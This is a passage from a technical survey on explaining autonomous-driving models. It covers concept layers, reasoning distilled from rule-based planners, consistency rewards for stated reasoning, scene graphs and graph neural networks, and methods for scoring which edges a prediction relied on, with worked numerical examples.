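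The small loss in driving performance may therefore mean that the chosen concepts cover nearly everything that matters to the planner, or that the units carry more information than their labels describe. One way to check is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the scoring network. If the driving becomes much worse, the network was using information in the decimals that the labels don't explain, although some of that information may be legitimate, such as uncertainty about whether a vehicle is there. Another way is to place debris on the road and see whether the stopped-vehicle unit responds.

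Concepts can also simply be wrong. The Rundown AI points to errors in concept classification in the study's supplementary results. For a rare concept, even a small error rate can make most reports on the display false. Suppose a concept applies in 1% of scenes, and a classifier detects 90% of these but also responds in 2% of the others. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is

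0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) ≈ 31%.

Such a classifier is right in about 98% of scenes, but most of its alarms are false, and a person watching the display would mainly see the alarms.

An explanation can be faithful even when the concept it reports is false. There was no stopped vehicle near the cone, but "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly described what the planner had acted on. Precision measures whether the display describes the road correctly, which may matter to a passenger. But an engineer looking for the planner's mistakes needs to see the false values that influenced the driving, and hiding or correcting them on the display would make the explanation less faithful.

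### Reasons taken from a planner's own records

A concept layer can report only the concepts its designers listed. Written reasoning is more flexible, but people or language models inferred most of the reasons used to train driving VLAs from recorded drives. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its reasons from rule-based planners, which are programs written by engineers in which every step towards the trajectory can be inspected.

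Gao and colleagues used three such planners in simulation. IDM adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe gap to whatever is ahead. IDM-MOBIL adds rules for changing lanes. PDM-Closed generates several candidate trajectories, checks them for safety and progress, and picks the best-scoring one. While a planner drove through a scene, they recorded which object or rule limited its speed, how large the gap was, and which candidates it rejected and why, without altering its calculations. For scenes near a traffic cone, they preferred records from PDM-Closed, which drove best there. If PDM-Closed slowed down beside a cone, the record would show which faster trajectories it had considered and which test they had failed.

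A second program converts each record into text with four parts: the scene, the rule or object that constrains the car, the candidates or gaps the planner considered, and the decision. Gao and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, to write this text from camera images and the car's recent motion before it outputs a trajectory. In one training example, the car is approaching a red light at 4.3 metres per second. According to the text for the first half-second, the light is 11.6 metres away and the car needs a gap of 12.9 metres, so it should brake at 0.28 metres per second squared. Nine more steps follow until the car has stopped.

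The researchers trained one version on trajectories alone, one on concise texts, and one on detailed texts about three times as long. The errors below are three-second ADEs, and a miss is a trajectory whose error exceeds a fixed threshold.

| Text used in training | ADE, three cameras | Misses, three cameras | ADE, eight cameras | Misses, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
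| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

Adding the text cut the error by about half with eight cameras and by nearly as much with three, and the concise version accounted for most of the improvement. In the open-loop test, the model had to reproduce a planner's trajectory, so the error measures how closely it imitates the planner rather than how well it drives. The 77,558 examples come from only 520 scenarios, which leaves about 78 for testing, so the small difference between concise and detailed text could be noise.

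Training on records from all three planners worked better than training on records from any one of them. A model trained only on IDM-MOBIL, which handles turns and junctions poorly, had a three-second error of 3.60 metres with three cameras. Choosing the best planner for each type of scene reduced this to 0.26 metres, but picking one at random for each scene did almost as well, at 0.28 metres. Gao and colleagues discarded drives that ended in a collision or left the road. A planner can avoid both and still drive badly, so the remaining records may accurately describe poor decisions.

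### Faithful to the teacher, not necessarily to the student

Gao and colleagues describe their reasoning as "action-bearing by construction", which is true of the training data. When the recorded reason for IDM's braking is a red light, the light did determine the braking, and no annotator had to guess. These labels are better evidence of what caused the driving they describe than the human explanations in BDD-X or the labels that NVIDIA's annotators write for Alpamayo.

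The trained network learns to produce text and trajectories that resemble IDM's, with the images available for both, but it does not run IDM's rules. It could learn to write "red light, gap too small" from one set of image features and to slow down because of another, such as the brake lights of cars in the next lane. Every sentence it wrote might then match what IDM would have recorded but still be wrong about why the network slowed down.

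Some of the text also requires the network to report things it cannot observe. In the red-light example, the text lists 37 objects within detection range. The planner can get that number from the simulator, but the network's three forward-facing cameras cannot see behind the car. Training still rewards the network for giving a plausible number.

Text and motion may be more closely linked here than in other VLAs, because the detailed text lists the speed after each half-second. For the red light, the first four speeds are 4.2, 3.8, 3.2 and 2.4 metres per second. Multiplying these by half a second gives 2.1, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 metres, which match the distances between the next waypoints to within about a centimetre. Once the network has written the speeds, it can compute most of the trajectory with simple arithmetic. This may be why the text reduced the error so much. If so, the network uses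 the text to calculate the trajectory.

However, it would not make the stated cause part of the calculation. The network could derive the waypoints from the speeds without using the words "red traffic light" beside them. A researcher could test whether each affects the trajectory by changing the speeds in one run and the cause in another. Gao and colleagues report no test of this kind. They list improved consistency of explanations among their contributions, but their result tables report only trajectory error. They acknowledge that readable reasoning does not guarantee correct behaviour.

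### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

If a model's error is lower with text than without it, that is evidence of what *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* calls functional reasoning, which improves the model's decisions. A trace can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing about a cone might give the network more steps of computation to plan with, whatever the words mean.

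On 200 driving samples, that paper compares Alpamayo 1.5 before and after reinforcement learning to see whether the two improve together. An annotator looked at the image and both versions' texts, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The paper then compares how close each version's trajectory was to the recording. Sideways error improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new text, but the trajectory also often improved when neither text fitted the scene, and even when the older text was better.

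This suggests that reinforcement learning can improve the driving without improving the reasoning. Like other human ratings, this one is weak evidence about faithfulness, because a poor explanation might still accurately describe why the model acted as it did.

The researchers responded by training a second network, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies in a model's output, and using its verdicts as a reward. The driving model first describes the scene, then gives a justification, then names a manoeuvre such as "yield, keep lane", and finally outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent:

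- the camera image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

The last check catches cases that the others can miss. For example, the justification may require a full stop at a crossing, while the manoeuvre is "yield" and the trajectory only slows the car down. Each step may look acceptable on its own, but the car does not make the required stop.

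To train Pinocchio, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 outputs, some of which they had deliberately corrupted. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's labels was 87%, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

In training, the driving model receives

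R = −ADE + Σ log Pₑ + F,

where Pₑ is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to pair e being consistent, and F is a small bonus for output in the right format or a large penalty for malformed output. The logarithm makes a single bad link expensive. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to about −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum is about −5.0, and the model loses as much as it would for an additional 4.5 metres of average trajectory error.

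### What the consistency reward achieved

The researchers trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with two alternatives, a reward for trajectory error alone and a reward like Alpamayo's, in which a vision-language model grades the text against a reference. They used Gemini to judge the consistency of the results.

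| Reward | ADE | Scene fits image | Trajectory fits justification | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Grade for the text | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The 4% and 18% gains in faithfulness that the paper claims are percentage-point differences in the last column. Pinocchio's advantage comes from the checks that involve the trajectory. The model trained with Pinocchio describes the scene less accurately than the one graded on its text. Nearly two in five of the Pinocchio model's outputs still fail at least one check, and its trajectory error is about 4% higher than that of the model rewarded only for trajectories.

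Part of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences, because Gemini both supplied the labels Pinocchio was trained on and judged the final results. The model that graded texts for comparison was not trained on Gemini's labels. A test with human judges would show how much of the four-point lead remains.

The researchers also tried a reward that is closer to the edit tests on finished VLAs. It was higher when the model was more confident in its trajectory after its own text than after text supporting a different manoeuvre. With this reward, 43.9% of outputs were consistent, almost the same as with the reward for trajectory error alone. Training a model to depend on its text apparently does not ensure that the text describes the scene or the motion correctly. The model trained with Pinocchio had high consistency, but this does not show that its trajectory depends on its text, and the paper doesn't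 report what happens when someone edits that text.

### Why passing every check is not proof

The paper gives a formal reason for this limit. It defines a strictly faithful model as one in which each step depends only on the step before it. With o for the camera images, z₁ for the scene description, z₂ for the justification, z₃ for the manoeuvre and a for the trajectory, the probability of a complete output is

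p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃).

The images appear only in the first factor, so they can affect the trajectory only through the text. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right.

The researchers argue that each step in such a model takes all its relevant content from the previous one, so an infallible judge would pass the model on all five checks every time. Failing a check therefore proves that a model is not strictly faithful, but an unfaithful model could also pass all five by choosing its trajectory directly from the images and writing a matching text alongside. If a shadow makes the car brake beside a cone, the model can still output a braking trajectory with a coherent text that describes the cone, argues that it calls for caution and names the manoeuvre "slow down", but never mentions the shadow.

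Even the claim that faithful models pass every check assumes that the models use words as people do. If a model turned right whenever it wrote "turn left" and had no other way of choosing a turn, its motion would depend entirely on its text, but it would fail the check between manoeuvre and trajectory. Such a mismatch is plausible, since repeating the meaningless word "depicts" made ORION plan to travel less far.

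The strict definition is also impractical. "Keep lane, slow down" does not specify how the lane bends, so a decoder that received only those words could not follow the lane. A usable model also needs the images, or at least a map of the road, to output its waypoints, so a shadow can still influence the braking without appearing in the text. CW-Net avoids this problem because its candidate trajectories already exist when the concepts are used, and the concepts are needed only to select among them.

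The researchers expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. To test this, they had Gemini insert a hazard into images of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text recognised the hazard, whether the trajectory reacted to it, and whether the text and trajectory matched. The model trained with Pinocchio met the combined standard in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5, which the paper reports as a 1.6-fold improvement.

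Scoring the trajectory and the text separately is more informative. For the model trained with Pinocchio, the trajectory reacted properly in 21 scenes (31.8%), while the text properly recognised the hazard in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, the motion responded to a hazard that the text had missed or described poorly. These responses were useful, but they are what one would expect if the images influenced the trajectory without passing through the explanation.

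### Rejecting actions that contradict the plan

Developers can also enforce agreement between a machine's stated plan and its actions while it is running. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* cites a 2026 method by Wu and co-authors that does this for robots that write a plan before they move, discarding action sequences that are inconsistent with the plan. For example, if a robot arm writes that it will pick up a cup, the method rejects a movement that would close the gripper on the bowl next to the cup.

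A check of this kind gives the text some control over the motion, even if the network that proposes the movements doesn't use it. Replacing "cup" with "bowl" would change which movements pass. How much control the text has depends on how well the check predicts what a movement will lead to and judges whether that matches the sentence. It also depends on which movements are proposed. If the sentence mentions the cup but every proposed movement heads for the bowl, the robot has to stop, try again or act against its plan.

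Like the reward for agreement in Alpamayo's training, the check covers the stated action but not the reason given for it. The check can also enforce a bad plan. If a model writes that it will slow down for a cone outside its lane, the check rejects trajectories that pass the cone without slowing.

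## Representing traffic as a graph

A scene graph reduces a street to nodes for things such as cars, cones and lanes, and labelled edges for the relations between them. Suppose a car that plans only from this graph brakes near a cone and a shadow on the road. An engineer could check whether the graph placed the cone in the car's lane. The shadow would have no node, so it could have affected the braking only by causing an error in the graph, such as a node for a vehicle that wasn't there.

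### From images to nodes and edges

Before software can relate two objects, it has to find them and follow them from frame to frame. Mylavarapu, Sandhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards Accurate Vehicle Behaviour Classification With Multi-Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, using video from a single camera on a moving car. One network outlined the vehicles, and another labelled lane markings and poles, which served as fixed landmarks. They used optical flow, a measure of how each pixel moves between frames, to link the outlines of each vehicle over time.

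The researchers then converted the image positions to a bird's-eye view. An image shows the direction of a point but not its distance, so they assumed that the point lies on the ground and used the camera's height to calculate the distance. For a level camera at height h above a flat road, a point at an angle φ below the horizon is h / tan φ away. With the camera 1.5 metres up, an angle of 3 degrees gives 29 metres and 2.5 degrees gives 34. A small error in the image position, or a slight slope in the road, can therefore shift a distant vehicle by several metres in the graph.

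Designers decide which objects become nodes and which relations become edges. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) represents roadworks with nodes for the detected objects, the car, three lanes and the road, and with edges for direction, proximity and lane membership. If the rule for lanes assigned a cone at the kerb to the right lane, the graph would wrongly show an obstacle in that lane.

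Programs that draw scene graphs for ordinary photographs do poorly on traffic. *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) attributes this to the heavy overlap between the boxes around road users in crowded scenes and to the models' bias towards simple, frequent relations such as "on". It is little use to a planner to know that a car is on the road, since this is nearly always true.

The simplest rule for edges connects any two road users within a certain distance of each other. Mo, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *SparScene* that this rule links cars on opposite sides of a median barrier, which barely affect each other, and misses a distant car that is about to merge. *SparScene* instead connects two vehicles only if the map shows a short route between their lanes. It still uses distance to match vehicles to lanes, assigning each vehicle to every lane within about 10 metres.

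A graph also has to represent change, because objects enter and leave the view and a relation may exist in only some frames. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) represents each object with one lasting node and a separate state node for every frame, with edges between successive states. An engineer can then follow the cone through the clip and find the frame where its relation to the car changed.

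### One round of message passing

A graph neural network updates each node with numbers from its neighbours, a step that researchers call message passing. If the graph has several types of relation, each type has its own learned weight:

hᵢ′ = ReLU(W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ (1/cᵢᵣ) Σⱼ Wᵣhⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the current list of numbers for node i, and W₀ is the self-weight. For each relation r, the inner sum runs over the neighbours j that have that relation to node i, cᵢᵣ is the number of those neighbours, and Wᵣ is the relation's weight. ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

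Take a graph with a single number per node. The ego car, the one with the camera, has the value 0.2 and a self-weight of 0.5. A braking car ahead has the value 1.0, and the relation "ahead" has the weight 0.9. A car beside has the value 0.5, and "beside" has the weight 0.2. The ego car's new value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The braking car supplied 0.9 of this, and without its edge the result would be 0.2.

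The formula averages over neighbours that share a relation, which can weaken a warning. If a second car ahead were driving steadily and had the value 0, the "ahead" term would fall to 0.45 and the result to 0.65, even though the first car was braking just as hard.

A second round brings in objects that have no edge to the ego car. Suppose a truck with the value 1.0 is ahead of the braking car, and neither the braking car nor the car beside has any other incoming edges. After the first round, the braking car has the value 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.4, and the car beside has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the same weights, the second round gives the ego car

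0.5 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.86.

The truck accounts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.81 of this total. Someone who looked only at the ego car's own edges would not see the truck's influence. In a real network, each node has dozens of numbers, and each round has its own weight matrices.

### Recognising what other vehicles are doing

Mylavarapu and colleagues used this formula to sort vehicles into six classes: parked, moving away from the camera, moving towards it, changing lanes from left to right, changing lanes from right to left, and overtaking. In each of ten frames, they linked every pair of objects according to whether one was to the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right of the other in the bird's-eye view. Each node initially held only the object's type, vehicle or landmark, so all other information came from the edges.

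A car that drives away starts below a lane marking in the bird's-eye view and ends above it. A parked car stays in the same position relative to the marking while the camera passes both. Overtaking is harder to recognise because it means passing a moving vehicle, and that vehicle's motion has to be inferred from its own relations to the markings. Within each frame, two rounds of message passing give each node information about its neighbours' relations. An LSTM then combines the ten frames, an attention layer weights them, and a final layer predicts the class.

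The main test used about 4,000 frames from ApolloScape, a Chinese dataset. The system recognised 94% of parked vehicles, 85% of those moving away, 89% of those moving towards the camera, 84% of one kind of lane change and 86% of the other, and 72% of overtaking vehicles. But of the 157 vehicles it labelled as overtaking, only 53 were overtaking, and 83 were moving away.

For comparison, the researchers gave an LSTM with attention the distances and angles between objects instead of a graph. The LSTM recognised 13% of overtaking vehicles and 8% and 27% of the lane changes. The graph network's results also depended on its other parts. Without the attention layer, it recognised only 41% of overtaking vehicles.

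The researchers then tested the ApolloScape model on other datasets without retraining it. It recognised between 93% and 99% of each class on the European dataset KITTI and on Indian roads with buses and tankers. Models trained on those much smaller datasets recognised between 74% and 89%. A graph helps here because it omits appearance, so a tanker and a hatchback are both represented as vehicles. But the test was much easier because it left out lane changes and overtaking, which the other datasets lacked. Leaving out the same classes on ApolloScape also raises the accuracy for vehicles moving away, from 86% to 98%.

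### Putting the change into the edges

The group's second system, described in *Understanding Dynamic Scenes using Graph Convolution Networks* (Mylavarapu, Sandhu and colleagues, 2020), compresses the ten frames into one graph. Fixed rules convert each sequence of quadrants into one of five relations: moved forward, moved backward, moved left to right, moved right to left, or no change. For example, an object that goes from the bottom left of another to its top left has moved forward. Because the rules identify these movements, the network no longer needs an LSTM to detect them.

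Mylavarapu and colleagues also wrote an entirely rule-based classifier. It gives each vehicle the class that matches most of its relations, then labels a "moved forward" edge between two vehicles as overtaking if neither is parked or oncoming. The table shows the percentage of each class that the systems recognised on ApolloScape.

| Behaviour | One graph per frame, with LSTM | Combined graph, rules | Combined graph, network | Combined graph, network with attention |
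|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away | 85 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Moving towards | 89 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Parked | 94 | 98 | 94 | 98 |
| Lane change, left to right | 84 | 81 | 97 | 97 |
| Lane change, right to left | 86 | 87 | 93 | 97 |
| Overtaking | 72 | 90 | 86 | 89 |

The rules did better than the earlier network on every class except lane changes from left to right, which means that much of the gain came from the new graph rather than from learning. The best network was clearly better than the rules at lane changes. It also gave fewer false reports of overtaking, with 71% of its reports correct, against 36% for the rules. Averaged over all vehicles, however, it scored only two percentage points higher, at 97% against 95%. Its calculation is also unreadable, whereas anyone can follow the rules from a relation to a class.

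In this version, attention gives a weight to each type of relation. As a person would expect, the network gave most weight to "moved forward" for overtaking and to the sideways relations for lane changes. These weights have the same weakness as other attention maps, which is why some methods score edges by removing them and testing what changes. Attention did help the network learn from little data. With 5% of the training set, the network recognised 60% of overtaking manoeuvres and at least 94% of every other class.

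A new transfer test used data from Honda and included lane changes. The network trained on ApolloScape recognised 94% and 92% of the two types of lane change, compared with 91% and 85% for the same network trained on Honda's own data. It did worse on vehicles moving away, recognising 92% of them compared with 99%. The test again did not include overtaking.

### When neighbours improve a prediction

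Diehl, Brunner and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks for Modelling Traffic Participant Interaction*, directly predicted vehicles' future positions, which a label such as "overtaking" does not give. Their network received five seconds of positions and speeds for each vehicle on a highway and predicted its positions over the next five. They tested four ways of drawing the graph's edges, using NGSIM I-80, recordings of a busy merging area in the United States.

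| Edges for each vehicle | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.68 m |
| To the vehicle in front | 2.70 m |
| To up to eight vehicles around it | 1.93 m |
| To all vehicles | 2.41 m |

The edge to the vehicle in front did not help on its own, though it is probably the one a person would draw first. Connecting all vehicles helped, but less than connecting only the close ones, and it made the program about 50 times slower. In the final comparison, removing the relative positions stored in the edges raised the error from 1.89 to 2.39 metres.

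In that comparison, the network that included neighbouring vehicles had an error about 30% lower than a network that received only the vehicle's own motion (1.89 metres against 2.78). The second network was a weak baseline, since assuming constant speed gave an error of 2.58 metres. The error with neighbours was 27% lower than that. On HighD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways where only about 5% of vehicles changed lanes, including neighbours made no significant difference (0.47 metres with them and 0.45 without).

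Diehl and colleagues conclude that edges help where vehicles interact a lot and do no harm elsewhere. This is good evidence that the relations contain useful information. It doesn't show which neighbour influenced the prediction for a particular car, because the study compares separately trained networks, as do the experiments on driving models with and without reasoning.

### Graphs and transformers in 2025 and 2026

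Current graphs hold more detail than those of the systems above, which are six or seven years old. *HERMES* (2026), which predicts conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, describes every road user with nine numbers for position, speed, acceleration and heading. Its edges record distance, relative speed and difference in heading. It still uses separate weights for different types of relation, but the types are now vehicle–vehicle, vehicle–pedestrian and pedestrian–pedestrian. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) predicts the lane changes and trajectories of several vehicles at once, from a graph that changes with every frame. It puts each vehicle's motion and lane in the nodes and information about interaction and safety in the edges, which makes it easier to see where each kind of information enters.

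The main alternative is the transformer. Applied to traffic, it receives one list of numbers per vehicle, pedestrian or piece of lane and computes an attention weight for every pair. According to *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025), this amounts to message passing on a complete graph, in which every node has an edge to every other. A graph attention network, the type that worked best for Diehl and colleagues, is a transformer that attends only to a node's neighbours. *Everything is Connected* (2023) attributes part of the transformer's dominance to hardware, because graphics processors are very fast at the large, regular matrix multiplications that a complete graph requires.

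An explanation can use the missing edges in a sparse graph, because each one means that one road user cannot directly affect another. With 100 road users and at most eight neighbours each, a sparse graph has at most 800 directed edges. A complete graph has 9,900 and excludes no direct effects, so only the learned attention weights distinguish relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones. *Everything is Connected* describes a third option, in which the network infers its own graph. The edges are then an output that also needs explaining.

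Many current systems mix the two designs. *ProgD* (2025) uses transformer layers for the motion of road users and the road network, and a graph for the relations between road users and lanes. Graphs also adapt more easily to crowded scenes. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier model that considered only the 50 road users and 150 map elements nearest to its target, and a graph-based successor that can consider any number of them.

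Sparse graphs can now compete with large transformers in accuracy. Mo and colleagues compared models on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where each model predicts eight seconds of motion and is scored only on the best of its six trajectories.

| Model | Design | ADE | FDE | Misses | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneTransformer | Transformer | 0.612 m | 1.212 m | 15.6% | 15.3 million |
| HDGT | Graph | 0.593 m | 1.206 m | 15.1% | 12.1 million |
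| MTR++ | Transformer | 0.591 m | 1.194 m | 13.0% | 86.6 million |
| SparScene | Sparse graph | 0.592 m | 1.183 m | 15.6% | 3.2 million |

MTR++ has fewer misses and a marginally lower ADE than SparScene, although Mo and colleagues claim the best accuracy overall. The stronger result is that SparScene comes so close to MTR++ with less than 4% of the parameters. Their reported times, 5 milliseconds for SparScene and 118 for MTR++, are harder to compare because SparScene ran on a much newer graphics processor.

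### Finding the object that matters

Other work describes traffic in words instead of measurements. *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (2023) introduced a graph that records how objects relate in each frame, without distances or speeds. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (2024) extended it to several kinds of relation at once and updated the edges frame by frame. An edge might record that a pedestrian is close to the car and moving towards it, which a person can easily understand.

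*Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph to find the relevant object in a scene. Each node contains only an object's type. The edges describe distance in steps from "very close" to "very far", how the objects move relative to each other, and how their bounding boxes line up along each axis. After two rounds of message passing with attention, the network combines the numbers for the ego car, another object and the edge between them to predict whether that object is relevant.

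Earlier classifiers for these graphs processed each pair of objects in isolation. The graph neural network can take the surroundings into account, such as a van parked between the car and a pedestrian. Belmecheri and colleagues tested this on 2,465 graphs from nuScenes, a driving dataset, in which DriveLM's human annotators had marked the relevant objects.

| Method | Accuracy | Flagged objects that were relevant | Relevant objects found |
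|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 87.1% | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| Random forest | 70.8% | 8.8% | 71.9% |
| AdaBoost | 71.9% | 9.4% | 74.7% |

The context roughly halved the number of false alarms for each correct one, but more than four in five alarms were still false. The network also found fewer of the relevant objects than either older method, although the paper claims improvement on every measure. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the reported rates imply that only about one object in 26 was relevant, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 96% of the time. One version of the network flagged almost nothing, reaching 96.2% accuracy while finding 6.7% of the relevant objects.

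Even a perfect score would mean only that the network picks the object a person would have picked. The network has no access to the planner, so its explanation of why the car braked is a rationalization.

### What an engineer can read in the graph

A graph limits the information a network could have used, provided that the nodes contain only readable values and the network has no other input. In the two systems from 2020, the complete input is a set of object types and named relations, so the network cannot have relied on a vehicle's flashing turn signal. This guarantee no longer holds if a designer adds image features to the nodes, because those numbers can encode a shadow, the turn signal or anything else in the picture.

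Inside the network of the 2020 system with one graph per frame, the first round gives each vehicle 128 numbers that mix its own type with information from its neighbours, and none of these numbers stands for "braking" or "ahead". The second round adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. The edges can also be misleading on their own. SparScene first adds each vehicle's motion to the numbers for its lane, then passes the lane's numbers to other vehicles, so one car can affect another through the lane even if an engineer deletes the edge between them.

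In their review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that graph neural networks offer "an intuitive understanding but not quantitatively-precise insights", which they consider insufficient where safety is at stake. They also say that nobody can be sure such a network has learned the physical or social factors its designers had in mind. Yet they describe graph-based models as usually explainable. Both judgements are reasonable if the criticism refers to the calculation and the praise to its input. With one number per node, we could easily work out that the braking car supplied 0.9 of 1.1. With 128 numbers and several rounds, a drawing of the graph doesn't show how much each car contributed. Belmecheri and colleagues likewise call the inner workings of their network "somewhat opaque".

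The objection does not make graphs useless for explanation, because a researcher can still delete a named edge and measure what changes.

Information that never enters the graph cannot be recovered later. According to *3D Scene Graphs* (2026), badly drawn outlines, hidden objects and confused identities all lead to wrong edges. Mylavarapu and colleagues measured the effect of missing landmarks by training their first system with fewer of them. With half the landmarks, it recognised 72% of vehicles moving away instead of 85%, and 66% of lane changes from left to right instead of 84%. Its score for parked vehicles rose slightly because it had become biased towards that label. A moving car can look parked when there is no marking nearby for it to drive past. These networks had learned to cope with missing landmarks, so a network that loses them unexpectedly on the road might do worse.

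Designers also leave things out on purpose. A cone 30 centimetres from the lane and one 60 centimetres away can fall in the same quadrant, even if the car should slow down for only one of them. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* omits relations between two cones or barriers to avoid clutter. That is sensible for most scenes, but when a row of cones closes a lane, the graph has no edge linking one cone to the next. Graphs written out as text, such as those *GraphPilot* (2025) supplies to language-based driving models, have the same gaps, and fluent sentences can make them harder to notice.

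## Finding which interactions a graph network relied on

To find out which relations shaped a graph network's prediction, researchers score each edge by how much it contributed. This score is called edge importance. They can take the scores from attention weights, search for a small set of edges that is enough to preserve the prediction, or build a network that must infer which interactions exist before it predicts motion. The simplest approach is to delete an edge and rerun the network to see how the prediction changes.

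### Deleting one edge at a time

In the ego car example, the car's value after one round was 1.1. Deleting the braking car's edge lowers that value by 0.9, and deleting the edge from the car beside the ego car lowers it by 0.1. These drops exactly match what the two edges contributed.

This works because the example only adds numbers up. Suppose instead that the value is a braking score with a maximum of 1, and that a pedestrian is stepping into the road, with an edge that also contributes 0.9. The score is then

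min(1, 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9) = min(1, 2.0) = 1.

Removing either the braking car's edge or the pedestrian's edge lowers the sum to 1.1, so the score is still 1. Removing both lowers the score to 0.2. An engineer who deleted one edge at a time would conclude that neither the braking car nor the pedestrian mattered, although together they account for most of the score. Measuring how the score responds to small changes in each edge would give the same wrong answer, because the sum would stay well above 1.

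Deleting edges in groups reveals the problem. A systematic method is to add the edges in every possible order and average the effect of each edge, which gives its Shapley value. Here the braking car and the pedestrian get 0.43 each, and the car beside gets 0.03. But a graph with 20 edges has more than a million combinations of edges to run, and you can't tell from the averages that either strong edge would have been enough on its own.

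Deleting an edge can also make it look more important than the message it carries. In the earlier example with two cars ahead, one braking and one driving steadily, the steady car contributed 0 to the sum. But the network averages over cars with the same relation, so deleting the steady car's edge would raise the result from 0.65 to 1.1.

### Attention weights on a graph

A graph attention network computes a weight for each neighbour instead of taking a plain average. In GATv2, a widely used version, node i gets its new numbers in three steps:

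eᵢⱼ = aᵀ · LeakyReLU(Rhᵢ + Lhⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

hᵢ′ = b + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Lhⱼ

The first step scores neighbour j using the numbers of both j and the receiving node. R and L are learned matrices, a and b are learned lists of numbers, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative values. The second step uses softmax to turn the scores into weights α, and the third adds up the neighbours' messages, Lhⱼ, weighted by α.

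If the braking car scores 2, and the ego car and the car beside it each score 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A drawing of the graph would show a thick line from the braking car. But if the braking car's message is 0.1 and the message from the car beside the ego car is 3, they contribute 0.08 and 0.32, so the car with the thinner line contributes four times as much.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) points out another problem, which is that an edge has the same attention weight whichever node's prediction someone wants to explain. In the truck example, the edge from the truck to the braking car would have one weight, even if the truck mattered a lot to the braking car's next move and hardly at all to the ego car's. A network with several rounds also has several weights per edge, which Ying and colleagues had to average to get a single score.

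In *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*, Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023) tested whether attention identifies the most relevant neighbour. Real traffic data doesn't record which neighbour was relevant, so they generated 20,000 artificial graphs in which they knew. Each graph had a central node and two others, with one number per node. The network had to output the difference between the central node's number and that of its most relevant neighbour.

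In the first experiment, the neighbour with the larger number was always the relevant one, much as a driver might watch the vehicle with the highest relative speed. GATv2 gave that neighbour the highest weight every time, but the weight was often low. In the second experiment, relevance rose and then fell as the difference between a neighbour's number and the central node's number grew, so the relevant neighbour depended on the central node. GATv2 gave the relevant neighbour the highest weight in only 49.7% of cases. Picking one of the two neighbours at random would have done about as well, since the central node itself was never the right answer.

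Neumeier and colleagues traced the failure to the matrix R, through which the receiving car's own state affects the weights. Training can't adjust R when the inputs to LeakyReLU have the same sign for every neighbour, which happens easily in a graph with two or three neighbours. They replaced LeakyReLU with a smooth function, ln(1 + eˣ), and gave the central node a separate matrix so that the network could subtract one car's numbers from another's. This version chose correctly in 98.2% of cases. With the separate matrix but still using LeakyReLU, success depended on the random starting values.

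They conclude that a high attention weight can indicate relevance but isn't reliable evidence of it. But their test compares the weights with the relevance built into the data, not with what the network used. The failing network also made much larger errors in its output, so its weights may have accurately shown that it had learned to use the wrong neighbour, which an engineer would want to know. Belmecheri and colleagues suggest extracting more detailed explanations from the attention weights of their graph network. They would need to check those weights by removing edges, for the same reasons that attention maps need checking in language models.

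### Learning which edges to keep

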